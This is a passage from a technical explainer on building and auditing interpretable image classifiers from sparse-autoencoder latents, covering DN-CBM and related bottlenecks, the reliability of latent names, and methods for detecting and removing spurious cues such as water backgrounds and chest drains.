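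In the third step, the margin of error depends on how many images are labelled. A precision of 67% has a margin of about 8 percentage points when measured on 120 images that activate the latent, but about 27 points when measured on 12, which is too wide to distinguish a good name from a poor one.

A latent that fails the check may still be useful. If it responds consistently to blue surfaces, the engineer can rename it and repeat the third step with the new name. If it responds to water and sky for no apparent common reason, the name "water or blue sky" is clumsy but accurate, and readers of the classifier's explanations will know that the latent doesn't distinguish the two.

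## Training a classifier on named latents

After naming and checking the latents, an engineer can get a classifier by adding just one layer. Rao and colleagues add a linear layer to their dictionary for CLIP's image embeddings and call the result DN-CBM, short for Discover-then-Name concept bottleneck model. The image encoder and dictionary stay frozen, so a new task needs only labelled images and a new linear layer.

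### From activations to a decision

The engineer runs each labelled image through the encoder and the dictionary once and stores the latent activations fᵢ(x). Every class c then gets a score

s_c(x) = Σᵢ w_ci fᵢ(x)

where w_ci is the weight of latent i for class c. Training looks for the weights that minimise

−log( exp(s_y) / Σ_c exp(s_c) ) + λ Σ |w_ci|

averaged over the training images, where y is the correct class. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class scores well above the others. The second is an L1 penalty that pushes many weights to zero, so that each class depends on fewer latents. The names of the latents play no part in training.

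DN-CBM's linear layer has no constant term, so each class's score is exactly the sum of the latents' contributions, where a contribution is the latent's activation times its weight. Suppose a bird classifier has two classes and uses three latents. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so one set of weights is enough, and a positive total means "waterbird". The weights are +1.5 for "webbed feet", +2.0 for "water" and −1.2 for "bamboo".

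| Image | Webbed feet | Water | Bamboo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 2.0 × 2.0 = 4.0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Waterbird in bamboo | 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 × −1.2 = −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | 2.0 × 2.0 = 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The classifier gets the first image right and the other two wrong. An engineer could have suspected the errors from the first image alone, because water contributed 4.0 of the 5.5 points.

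The L1 penalty can make this kind of reliance worse. Suppose webbed feet and water always appear together in the training images, with activations of 1.0 and 2.0. Adding 4 points to the score takes a weight of 4 on "webbed feet" but only 2 on "water", so the penalty favours water because its activations are larger. Rescaling all the latents to the same spread removes this advantage. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) rescales its concept scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one before training the linear layer. But an absent concept then usually has a negative value instead of zero, so "no bamboo" can count as evidence for a waterbird and the explanations become harder to read.

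Rao and colleagues give example explanations for Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes. For two pictures of junkyards, the "corrosion" latent contributed most in both, followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other, matching the contents. "Alps" and "everest" contributed to "glacier", although a glacier need not be in either place. Rao and colleagues also average the contributions over all images of a class to see what the classifier generally relies on. Some latents respond to things that merely accompany their concept. For example, the "plane" latent was active on a picture of an airport terminal, which the researchers attribute to correlations that CLIP had learned.

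### Accuracy compared with other bottlenecks

Rao and colleagues trained DN-CBM on four datasets and compared it with three methods that use a separate concept list for each task. LF-CBM (the Label-Free CBM mentioned earlier) and LaBo get their lists from a language model, and CDM is a sparse concept-discovery method. These are the results with CLIP ViT-B/16:

| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
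|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.6% | 41.2% | 91.6% | 68.7% |
| LF-CBM | 75.4% | 50.6% | 94.6% | 77.4% |
| LaBo | 78.9% | – | 95.7% | 81.2% |
| CDM | 79.3% | 52.6% | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| DN-CBM | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |
| Linear probe | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |

DN-CBM scores at most one percentage point below the linear probe, even though it uses the same dictionary for all four tasks. Its largest lead over CDM is on Places365. Rao and colleagues suggest that the dictionary suits scenes because they contain many ordinary objects, which are common in its training images.

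The other differences are too small to rank the methods, especially since many baseline figures come from the original papers rather than new runs. The order also changes with the encoder. With a CLIP ResNet-50, DN-CBM reached 67.5% on CIFAR-100, below LaBo's 69.1% and the linear probe's 70.3%. Choosing a separate dictionary for that dataset raised DN-CBM's accuracy to 69.2%. With the larger ViT-L/14, LaBo was slightly better than DN-CBM on ImageNet (84.0% compared with 83.6%).

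The table also gives little information about how readable the classifiers are. Rao and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.1 and 1 for λ and kept whichever gave the best validation accuracy, so some of these classifiers may have had no penalty on their weights. For the ResNet-50 dictionary, they also chose the weakest of five sparsity penalties because it preserved zero-shot accuracy best.

PCBM-ReD, the 2026 method of Gong and colleagues, comes even closer to the linear probe. On 11 datasets with ViT-L/14, it averaged 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for the probe and 85.72% for LaBo. A second comparison, with the ResNet-50, includes DN-CBM:

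| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | 87.60% | 67.50% | 68.38% |
| CDM | 86.50% | 67.60% | 72.26% |
| PCBM-ReD | 88.61% | 70.03% | 72.01% |
| Linear probe | 88.80% | 70.10% | 72.14% |

DN-CBM does worst on bird species, which is expected because its dictionary lacks fine-grained concepts. PCBM-ReD uses a separate dictionary for each dataset, which can include concepts that matter for birds.

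The two methods also compute their scores differently. PCBM-ReD classifies the image embedding it has rebuilt from text embeddings, so its score for class c is

Σⱼ aⱼ (W_c · tⱼ) + b_c

where tⱼ is the text embedding of concept j, aⱼ is the amount of it in the image, and W_c and b_c are the weights and constant of a linear classifier that reads the rebuilt embedding. Gong and colleagues put no sparsity penalty on the class weights. They limit the number of non-zero aⱼ instead, but only to the 650 or more mentioned earlier.

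Such a loose limit almost guarantees high accuracy. Any 768 linearly independent vectors can exactly reproduce every embedding of 768 numbers, whatever words the vectors came from, and the classifier is then a linear probe written in different coordinates. With 650 well-chosen vectors, the reproduction is nearly exact. The zero-shot results are consistent with this, averaging 69.73% for PCBM-ReD and 69.69% for the original embeddings.

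PCBM-ReD beat the probe on ImageNet, 84.48% to 83.90%. But the probe used embeddings from before CLIP's final projection and PCBM-ReD used embeddings from after it, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the concepts help.

### The cost of allowing fewer concepts

Nobody can read an explanation with 650 terms, so the accuracy of a bottleneck means more when it comes with a limit on the number of concepts. Researchers count concepts in several ways:

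- The bottleneck size is the number of concepts available to the whole classifier. Gong and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the birds, nearly levelled off at 300 concepts and was still reasonable at 50.
- The Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) measures how many concepts the linear layer uses for a prediction. De Santis and colleagues generalise it to the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), which they measure on individual decisions.
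- Rao and colleagues count how many concepts it takes, on average, to reach 90% of an image's score. By this measure, they found classifiers that needed very few concepts per decision and were only slightly less accurate.

In the bird example, all three latents are available, but "water" and "webbed feet" account for the first image's entire score of 5.5. Both are needed to reach 90% of that score (4.95).

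Strict limits on the number of concepts can greatly reduce accuracy when a task has many classes. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) illustrates this, though its proposed method doesn't use sparse autoencoders. With ten concepts allowed on ImageNet, the method reached only 34.6% accuracy, which was still more than twice that of its LF-CBM baseline. A similar baseline with a CLIP model trained on 400 million images needed about 70 concepts to match the new method's accuracy with 20. The encoder and the way of scoring concepts therefore affect how many concepts a classifier needs.

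Classifying medical scans seems to take fewer latents, at least for easy tasks. Wesp and colleagues tested their dictionaries for CT and MRI slices on anatomical classification. They report that ten latents recovered 87.8% of the performance of the full BiomedParse embedding and 82.4% of DINOv3's, with diminishing gains from adding more.

These percentages overstate how much the latents recover, because they include the score a classifier would get by guessing. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5, which is 55% of the full BiomedParse embedding's 0.907. Ten latents scored about 0.80. They recovered about 73% of the full embedding's above-chance performance for BiomedParse and 61% for DINOv3. Ten latents still did much better than full dictionaries for a BiomedParse encoder with random weights,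 which scored between 0.606 and 0.651. The latents must therefore reflect something the encoder had learned.

Sparser activations can be easier to interpret but less useful for classification. Of the 32 DINOv3 dictionaries that Wesp and colleagues trained, the one with the most coherent latents ranked eleventh in performance. Olson and colleagues found that the effect of sparsity also depends on the encoder. Raising the sparsity penalty hurt classifiers trained on CLIP latents, while those trained on DINOv2 latents were little affected across a wide range of settings.

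### Images unlike the training set

If latents represent general concepts, a classifier built on them might cope better with unfamiliar images than one built on the embedding. The full results of Olson and colleagues' comparison show how many percentage points the dictionary added or took away on ImageNet and on four other collections with the same classes:

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
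|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet itself | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| New photographs | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Pencil sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Photographs selected to be difficult | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

The results only partly support Olson and colleagues' conclusion that the dictionaries improve generalisation. CLIP's gain on new photographs is about the same as its gain on ImageNet, so the classifier was better overall. On the difficult photographs and the artistic renditions, the CLIP classifier with a dictionary did worse than the one without. DINOv2's gain on difficult photographs is the best evidence for their conclusion, but its loss on artistic renditions is more than twice as large.

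A dictionary discards information but can still improve accuracy, partly because the ReLU makes the latents a nonlinear function of the embedding. A linear layer on the latents can therefore draw class boundaries that a linear probe on the embedding can't. Olson and colleagues found that dictionaries trained without a sparsity penalty did about as well as the original embeddings, which suggests that the extra width alone isn't enough. The lightly tuned baselines may also account for part of the gain.

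### Adding a concept the dictionary lacks

If the dictionary has no latent for webbed feet, training a larger dictionary, or one on more relevant images, may produce one. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead remove the latents they consider least useful and add units for concepts the user chooses, calling the result CB-SAE.

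They started with a dictionary of 65,536 latents, trained on ImageNet images, for a late layer of a large CLIP model. They named the latents with CLIP-Dissect and counted how many entries from several word lists appeared among the names. The names included 96.3% of a list of 1,197 common visual concepts, but only 72.8% of a list of 4,729 concepts that a language model had generated for ImageNet. This is a rough measure, since a latent can have the wrong name, and a concept can seem to be missing because its latent was given a near-synonym as a name.

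They also scored every latent on interpretability and steerability. A latent's interpretability is the CLIP-Dissect score of its name. Its steerability is how well it controls the output of another model, in this case LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. To measure this, they gave LLaVA a blank white image, set the latent to a high value, and prompted LLaVA to describe the image in one word. A latent named "bread" scores high if LLaVA answers "bread" or something close in meaning.

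Interpretability and steerability were nearly unrelated. About 38.7% of latents scored above average in interpretability and 43.9% in steerability, so 17.0% would be above average in both if the scores were independent. The actual figure was 18.8%. A latent with a convincing name is therefore only slightly more likely than any other to change the output in the way its name suggests. The other 81.2% of latents aren't necessarily useless, because the cut-offs are averages.

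CB-SAE keeps the 30,000 latents with the highest combined score and freezes them. It then adds one unit for each concept on the user's list that the remaining latents don't cover, and trains the new units with three objectives:

1. The retained latents and the new units together should reconstruct the original activation. At most five of the new units may contribute to any one reconstruction.
2. Each new unit's activations should follow the scores that a separate CLIP model gives its concept across the training images.
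3. When the reconstruction goes back through the new units' encoder, their activations should still follow those scores. This trains each unit's dictionary vector to carry the concept it stands for.

None of these steps requires people to label images. The table gives the average scores, with steerability measured while all other latents are at zero:

| Latents or units | Interpretability | Steerability |
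|---|---|---|
| All original latents | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Removed latents | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained latents | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Kulkarni and colleagues report average improvements of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across three models. Most of the gain in the table comes from removing the worst latents, which was bound to raise the averages and alone accounts for the rise from 0.154 to 0.238. The added units have the best interpretability scores, but they were trained on one CLIP model's scores and the evaluation used another CLIP model, which gives them an advantage over latents without such training. Steering also failed for some of them, such as the unit for "canine", which made LLaVA answer "computer" when activated.

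The researchers didn't train a classifier on CB-SAE, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Someone building a classifier may want to add units without removing any latents, because a latent that can't make LLaVA produce the right word might still help distinguish two species or reveal a spurious cue.

As with the older bottlenecks, an added unit gets its name whether or not the encoder can detect the concept, because CLIP scores even phrases like "sings at night". If CLIP's score for "webbed feet" is high for any picture of a lake, the unit with that name will learn to respond to lakes. Added units therefore need the same checks as the other latents.

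### Whether the names explain the decision

High accuracy is not evidence that a classifier's explanations are correct. If someone shuffled the names of DN-CBM's latents, its predictions and accuracy would stay the same, but its explanations would be nonsense.

Experiments with random words gave a similar result for classifiers that do use the text of their concepts. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) started from a method that improves zero-shot classification by adding GPT-3's descriptions to the class name, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". They replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj". Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% for plain CLIP, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. The descriptions seem to help mainly because the method averages over many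 versions of the prompt, and their meaning adds little.

This experiment has limited relevance to DN-CBM because it had no trained concept layer and every prompt still contained the class name, which accounted for most of the accuracy. De Santis and colleagues cite a more directly relevant result from 2023, in which a concept bottleneck reached similar accuracy when random words replaced its concepts.

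A small calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, (a, b), and the best linear probe for some class computes 3a + b. Two random words happen to have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the image's scores for them are a + b and a − b. A linear layer with weights 2 and 1 then gives

2(a + b) + 1(a − b) = 3a + b

which is exactly the probe's score. The explanation would read "2 × foot + 1 × loud". With at least as many independent word directions as there are numbers in the embedding, a linear layer can always do this.

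A correct name doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a latent's numerical activation can carry more information than the name suggests. If a "blue" latent is usually active at 0.8 on blue jays and 0.5 on kingfishers, the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart, although the explanation mentions only the colour. Researchers call this information leakage. The leaked information can also be spread over many latents. If the five concepts shown to a user contribute 0.4 each and 500 others contribute 0.01 each, the five add up to 2.0 and the rest to 5.0, so the explanation leaves out more than two-thirds of the score.

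Defenders of DN-CBM can reply that the objection applies to the names, not the latents. The decision is a sum of latent contributions, and an engineer can test each name with labelled images. Limiting the number of concepts also makes the random-word trick much harder, because ten random directions preserve only a small part of an embedding with hundreds of numbers. Good accuracy with ten concepts is evidence that the latents are useful for the task, but it doesn't show that their names are right.

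De Santis and colleagues take the objection more seriously. They regard a latent's name as a hypothesis that is often difficult to validate, so they prefer not to use the latents as the bottleneck. Their method, M-CBM, uses a dictionary only to identify the concepts a trained network has learned. GPT-4.1 names each latent from ten images that activate it and ten that don't, five of which closely resemble the activating images. It then labels up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not. The researchers train a new layer to predict these labels from the network's activations, and then train a sparse linear classifier on that layer's outputs.

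A "webbed feet" score in M-CBM therefore comes from a unit trained to predict whether GPT-4.1 would label an image as having webbed feet, so the name describes more closely what the score measures. De Santis and colleagues report that M-CBM is also more accurate than earlier bottlenecks at the same level of sparsity. Its main weakness is the labels. GPT-4.1 labels 25 small images at a time, which is cheaper but slightly less accurate than labelling them one by one. It also gets the 25 images that most activate the original latent as a reference, and if those all show lakes, it might label images by their resemblance to lakes. Even when the labels are correct, the new unit could learn to predict them from the wrong cue, just as the early bottlenecks could infer black wings from recognising a crow.

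A direct test of the names would replace the activations with human judgements. For each test image, people mark which of the classifier's concepts are visible. The engineer sets the activation of every visible concept to its usual value and the rest to zero, then runs the linear layer again. If accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, the named concepts are nearly sufficient to explain the decisions, whereas a fall to 40% means that much of the accuracy depended on something the names don't convey. Some of the drop could have other causes, since people make labelling errors and a yes-or-no mark doesn't record how much of a concept, such as water, is in the image. Repeating the test with several levels of each concept would help separate these causes.

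A simpler test for the bird classifier is to run it on images of swimming ducks, whose feet are usually under water. If the "webbed feet" latent still has an activation of 1.0, it must be responding to something else, such as the shape of the bill or the water itself, and the 1.5 points it adds to the score need a different label.

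## Finding the spurious concepts a classifier uses

The invented bird classifier in the last section got most of its waterbird score from the water, which was easy to see because it had only three latents. A real classifier may use thousands, so an engineer first needs a short list of suspect latents. The engineer then has to test each one, because a cue can accompany a label in the training images without the classifier using it.

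### Correlation in the data and reliance by the classifier

Bhalla and colleagues used SpLiCE, their method for rewriting image embeddings as sums of word embeddings, to look for suspicious concepts in CIFAR-100. They decomposed the images of each class and listed the most common concepts. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the top ten for the class "woman". For "man", the only clothing concepts in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then checked the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed them in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. They did a similar study of "desert" in the classes "camel" and "kangaroo".

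These findings are about the photographs, and they didn't involve training a classifier. If most of the camels in a collection stand in a desert, a classifier might learn to recognise sand or humps, and the concept list would be the same either way.

A classifier relies on a cue if its output would change when the cue changed and everything else stayed the same. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish this from the question of whether the encoder represents the cue at all. Suppose that adding water to a picture moves its embedding by an amount δ in the direction v. A linear classifier with weights w then changes its score by

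δ (w · v)

If a linear classifier's weight vector w is at right angles to v, the embedding direction for water, moving the embedding along v doesn't change the classifier's score. Another classifier could still use the information about water in the same embedding, so finding a "water" latent in the dictionary isn't evidence that this classifier relies on water.

The clearest evidence comes from pairs of images that differ only in the cue. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire built a version of Waterbirds in which each of 256 test birds appears on both land and water. If the prediction for a bird differs between its two images, the background must have caused the difference.

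| Observation | What it shows |
|---|---|
| "Swimwear" is common in images labelled "woman" | The cue and the label are correlated in the data |
| A latent is more active when the same birds are on water | The encoder represents the cue, or something that comes with it |
| A latent named "water" adds a lot to a bottleneck's waterbird score | The classifier relies on the latent, though the name may be wrong |
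| The prediction changes when only the background changes | The classifier relies on the background |

### Reading the weights of a concept bottleneck

In a bottleneck such as DN-CBM, an engineer can find suspects by reading the names of the latents that contribute most to the class scores. The weights alone are a poor guide, because a latent with a weight of 5 and a typical activation of 0.01 adds only 0.05 to the score. For a two-class problem with one set of weights, a better way to rank the latents is by

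wᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average activations of latent i on images of the two classes. These values add up to the difference between the classes' average scores, so each one is the latent's share of the separation. If "water" has a weight of 2.0 and average activations of 1.9 on waterbirds and 0.1 on landbirds, its share is 3.6.

A spurious cue that appears in few images can have a small average contribution even if it strongly affects those images. For example, if a hospital's metal token adds 6 points to the score but appears in only 1% of the x-rays of one class, its average contribution over that class is only 0.06 points. The engineer should therefore also list the latents with the largest contribution to any single image.

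This is direct evidence that the classifier relies on the latents, since its score depends only on them. The latents' names are less certain, so it makes sense to apply the checks described earlier to every latent near the top of the list, including those with harmless names.

### Projecting a linear probe onto the dictionary

Most existing classifiers aren't bottlenecks, but a dictionary can still help to interpret them. Kaushik and colleagues do this for an ordinary linear probe, whose weights θ apply directly to the embedding. They compute

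αᵢ = dᵢ · θ

for every latent i, where dᵢ is its dictionary vector, scaled to length 1. Because the embedding x is approximately a sum of dictionary vectors, the probe's score is approximately

θ · x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) αᵢ

so αᵢ plays the same role as a weight in a bottleneck. It gives the change in the score when the latent's activation rises by 1.

This method produced the lists of names for the blonde-hair classifier described earlier. With the group-sparse dictionary, the names of the latents with the largest αᵢ included words for girls and women. This fits the known correlation between blonde hair and gender in CelebA, and suggests that the probe gives blonde men lower scores than equally blonde women. Comparing the probe's error rates for blonde men and blonde women would test this directly.

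A latent can have a large αᵢ and still have little effect on the classifier's scores. "Golden retriever" is also among the listed names, although celebrity portraits presumably contain few dogs. The latent's direction may resemble that of blonde hair because the dogs and the hair are both golden. It would then be inactive on most portraits and add nothing to their scores. Alternatively, the latent may respond to blonde hair and be misnamed. Multiplying αᵢ by the latent's average activation on the portraits would distinguish the two cases. The engineer should also check the most negative values of αᵢ, since a latent for men that lowers the "blonde" score would never appear in a list of the highest values.

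The formula uses the latent's dictionary vector rather than its row of encoder weights. Fel and colleagues explain that the encoder row is good for detecting a concept, while the dictionary vector describes how the activation changes when the concept is present. In a made-up example with two-number embeddings, water moves the embedding along (1, 0) and boats move it along (0.8, 0.6). An encoder row of (0.6, −0.8) detects water without responding to boats. Adding water doesn't change the score of a probe with weights (0, 1), and the dictionary vector correctly gives α = 0. The encoder row would give −0.8, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that water counts heavily against the class.

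The approximation leaves out a constant and θ · (x − x̂), the contribution of whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The second term can contain a spurious cue that no latent represents. An engineer can calculate this term for every image, and if it differs a lot between classes, the list of suspected spurious concepts is incomplete.

A classifier with several layers after the embedding has no single θ. The engineer can instead use the gradient of the score, which measures how fast the score changes in each direction. The gradient differs from image to image, so the engineer has to average the results over many images.

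### Comparing images with and without the cue

An engineer who suspects a cue and has some images labelled for it can compare each latent's average activation on images with and without the cue. The latents with the largest differences respond to the cue. The comparison has to be between images of the same class, as the Waterbirds training set shows.

Suppose a "webbed feet" latent has an activation of 1 on every waterbird and 0 on every landbird, whatever the background. There are 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds on water, so the latent's average activation there is 0.85. On land, where there are 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds, the average is 0.02. The difference of 0.83 makes it look like a water latent. Comparing the two backgrounds separately for waterbirds and landbirds gives the correct difference of 0 for each.

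The comparison needs some images in which the cue appears without the class, or the class without the cue. If every waterbird in the collection is on water, no calculation on those images can separate the bird's effect from the water's. The engineer then has to find a few counterexamples elsewhere or make them by editing pictures.

These differences show which latents respond to the cue, so the classifier's weights have to come in before they say anything about reliance. Let Δᵢ be latent i's average difference with the class held fixed. In a bottleneck, the sum

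Σ wᵢ Δᵢ

is the amount by which the cue changes the average score, and each term is the part that goes through one latent. A latent with a large Δᵢ and a weight of zero responds to the cue but doesn't affect the decision. Other things may still differ between the two sets of images. Photographs of birds on water may show them from further away, for example, so pairs of images with the same bird are better when they are available.

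### Testing the suspects on a face classifier

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared concept activations with a classifier's predictions and also ran an experiment on the classifier. They trained a single-layer classifier on CLIP embeddings of the CelebA portraits to predict whether the person was a man or a woman, and it reached an F1 score of about 0.99. They then compared its predictions with the activations of six latents from their Matryoshka dictionary, named "bearded", "blondes", "glasses", "black", "hair" and "ginger". The first three were clearly associated with gender. "Bearded" was associated with predictions of "man", "blondes" with "woman", and "glasses" modestly with "man".

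The comparison alone can't show that the classifier relies on a latent. The classifier's predictions almost always match the labels, so any latent that is more active on pictures of men will also be more active on pictures it classifies as male, even if the classifier doesn't use that latent.

In one experiment, the researchers took a portrait of a woman, raised the activation of one latent at a time, and converted the result back into a CLIP embedding for the classifier. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" moved the prediction towards "man", and raising "blondes" moved it towards "woman". A portrait of a man gave consistent results.

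This is evidence of reliance, but it comes from only two portraits. Raising a latent far above its usual range can also produce an embedding unlike that of any real photograph. Zaigrajew and colleagues use the levels at which the probabilities flatten out to measure the strength of each association. But a probability must flatten out as it approaches 0 or 1, so the change in the score over the latent's normal range would be a more useful measure. Raising unrelated latents by the same amount would also help.

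A test with real glasses would complement this one, since the "glasses" latent may also respond to other things. Bhalla and colleagues instead removed glasses from their word-based decompositions, and the accuracy of zero-shot gender classification fell only from about 98% to 96%.

The decomposition itself caused half of that drop, as it scored 97% before they removed anything. Glasses therefore seem to matter little for that classifier, though Zaigrajew and colleagues tested a different one.

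An engineer can also test what a classifier relies on by covering part of the picture. In experiments on ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues masked one region at a time and compared the drop in the class score with the drop from masking an equal area elsewhere. This control is important because covering any part of a picture can disturb a classifier. For an ordinary parachute classifier, covering the canopy and covering the person each lowered the score by about 7%, so the classifier relied on the person about as much as on the canopy.

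### Having a language model judge the highlighted patches

When researchers don't already suspect a particular concept, they have to go through the latents and decide which ones look spurious. Fel and colleagues had a language model do this for the task of recognising pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest x-rays. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on the x-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

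The researchers made this problem as severe as possible by training on 1,152 images from CheXpert, a public collection, in which 576 patients had both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 had neither. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings of RAD-DINO, an encoder for x-rays. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data. This gap is good evidence that the classifier relied on the drain or something that comes with it, although each test group had only 25 patients.

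To find the latents responsible, they trained a TopK autoencoder with 12,288 latents on RAD-DINO's patch tokens. They kept the 120 latents whose highest activation in an image best separated training images with and without pneumothorax. Since pneumothorax and drains always occur together in these images, this step can't distinguish a latent for drains from one for collapsed lungs.

The language model, Claude Opus 5.5, made that distinction. For each latent, it received a row of the five training x-rays that activated the latent most, with a coloured overlay on the patches where the latent was active. It had no access to drain labels, activation statistics or the classifier. The researchers tried two prompts:

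- The tube prompt explained that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain. It asked how specifically the highlighted patches marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, from 0 (not at all) to 10.
- The general prompt never mentioned drains. It asked whether the patches marked a spurious cue, with 0 for clear evidence of pneumothorax, 5 for neutral or ambiguous structures and 10 for a clearly spurious cue.

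Fel and colleagues kept latents that scored at least 8. The tube prompt selected 24 of the 120 latents and the general prompt selected 38, with 18 in common. Both selected a latent that the model described as the course of a chest drain across the lung. The general prompt also found latents for heart monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black strip along its edge. The general prompt is the better test of discovery because the tube prompt names the cue to be found, but the general prompt also lists medical devices among its examples of spurious cues.

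This procedure uses the locations where the latent is active, whereas PCBM-ReD's filter rates only a concept's wording. The overlay can still mislead, as in the earlier spilled-pills example.

The researchers checked the selected latents against the drain direction they had calculated from labels. They scored 600 x-rays, 150 for each combination of disease and drain, by how strongly each image activated the selected latents. Within each disease group, they paired the highest-scoring 40% of images with the lowest-scoring 40%. From the differences between the paired embeddings they built a set of eight directions, starting with the average difference. The projection of the labelled drain direction onto the space spanned by these eight had a length of 0.982 for the tube prompt and 0.983 for the general one, where 1 means complete coverage. Eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space would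 give about 0.10.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the selected latents respond to drains. Seven of the eight directions are those in which the paired images differ most, so they might cover much of the drain direction even if the latents were poorly chosen. Repeating the procedure with randomly chosen latents would test this. A more direct check would compare each latent's activation in pneumothorax patients with and without a drain.

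The procedure also depended on drain labels. Fel and colleagues ranked the images without them, but used them to assemble the balanced set of 600. In the original training set, every patient with a pneumothorax has a drain, so ranking their images couldn't have separated those with drains from those without.

The language model selects latents without examining the classifier, so its selection shows only which concepts the classifier might rely on. The researchers found evidence of reliance when they retrained the classifier with a penalty on the selected directions. In several settings, its worst-group accuracy then matched or exceeded that of balanced training.

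### Cues without names

All four approaches work best when the cue is something a person can see and name. Cameras and scanners also leave traces, such as slight differences in brightness, noise or sharpness. If one hospital treats most of the pneumothorax patients and its scanner produces slightly brighter images, a classifier may learn to use brightness as a cue. Cosine matching would still assign the latent a word, and a language model given five slightly bright x-rays might well describe the anatomy instead.

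SpLiCE is especially likely to miss such cues. Bhalla and colleagues treat lighting and camera orientation as noise that a decomposition into concepts should ignore, and SpLiCE's vocabulary has no entry for a scanner's noise pattern. Some photographic properties with common names can appear, though, and the decompositions included "macro shot" and a phrase for black and white.

An engineer can look for these cues without naming them by using the images' metadata. Comparing average activations between hospitals, cameras or years, again with the class held fixed, will show which latents respond to the source of an image. A latent with a large contribution and no convincing name should also still be considered possibly spurious.

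### Cues spread over many latents

A cue can have a large effect even if no single latent stands out. Suppose water raises a waterbird score by 4 points through 200 latents that add 0.02 each, while "webbed feet" adds 1.5 through one latent. "Webbed feet" will come first in the list of top latents, and water won't appear. The sum Σ wᵢ Δᵢ still shows water's effect because it includes the small contributions, but computing it requires images labeled for the cue.

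The x-ray study suggests that this happens in practice. The tube prompt selected 24 latents, covering tubes in different positions and at different angles. Retraining the classifier also worked better with eight directions than with one. Fel and colleagues suggest that this is because drains vary in side, course and position, or because the selection includes several different cues. An engineer who finds one drain latent should therefore look for others with similar images before concluding that the cue has a small effect.

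### Backgrounds that are legitimate evidence

Even after we show that a classifier relies on the background, we still have to decide whether it should. Waterbirds are more common on water, so a birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake reasonably takes the lake into account.

Relying on the background does harm when the classifier gives it more weight than it deserves in deployment. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water, so a water background multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 19. At a site where 60% of waterbirds and 40% of landbirds are on water, it should multiply them by only 1.5. The background is still evidence there, but a classifier that learned the factor of 19 would be far too confident in it.

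In other cases, the answer depends on what the label is for. Beards are useful evidence if the aim is to reproduce CelebA's gender labels, while glasses are harder to justify. A chest drain is strong evidence that a patient has had a pneumothorax, so a researcher counting past cases in an archive might accept it. But a doctor using the classifier to find new cases can't rely on it, because patients with an undiagnosed pneumothorax don't have a drain.

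## Removing spurious concepts by switching latents off

Once an engineer has found latents that a classifier shouldn't use, the simplest correction is to set their activations to zero whenever the classifier runs. This leaves the encoder, dictionary and weights unchanged, so it is easy to undo.

The invented bird classifier has weights of +1.5 for "webbed feet", +2.0 for "water" and −1.2 for "bamboo". It misclassified a waterbird in bamboo as a landbird because "webbed feet" contributed +1.5 and "bamboo" contributed −2.4, giving a score of −0.9. With the two background latents switched off, the score is +1.5 and the bird is correctly classified as a waterbird.

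The landbird on water is harder to fix. All 4.0 points of its score came from the water, so switching the backgrounds off leaves a score of 0, which favours neither class. The engineer could subtract 0.75 from every score, which puts the boundary halfway between the two birds' scores. This only works because the classifier already has a latent for webbed feet, since switching latents off can't add evidence that the classifier never learned to use.

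### Keeping or removing the bird concepts

Rao and colleagues tested this kind of correction on Waterbirds-100, where every training bird is on the matching background. They trained a DN-CBM with a strong penalty on the weights, then kept only the five largest weights for each class. The concepts for "landbird" were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic". Those for "waterbird" were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". The researchers looked at the names and sorted the ten concepts by hand into five bird concepts and five others. They then measured accuracy with each set switched off:

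| Test images | All ten concepts | Bird concepts only | Other concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
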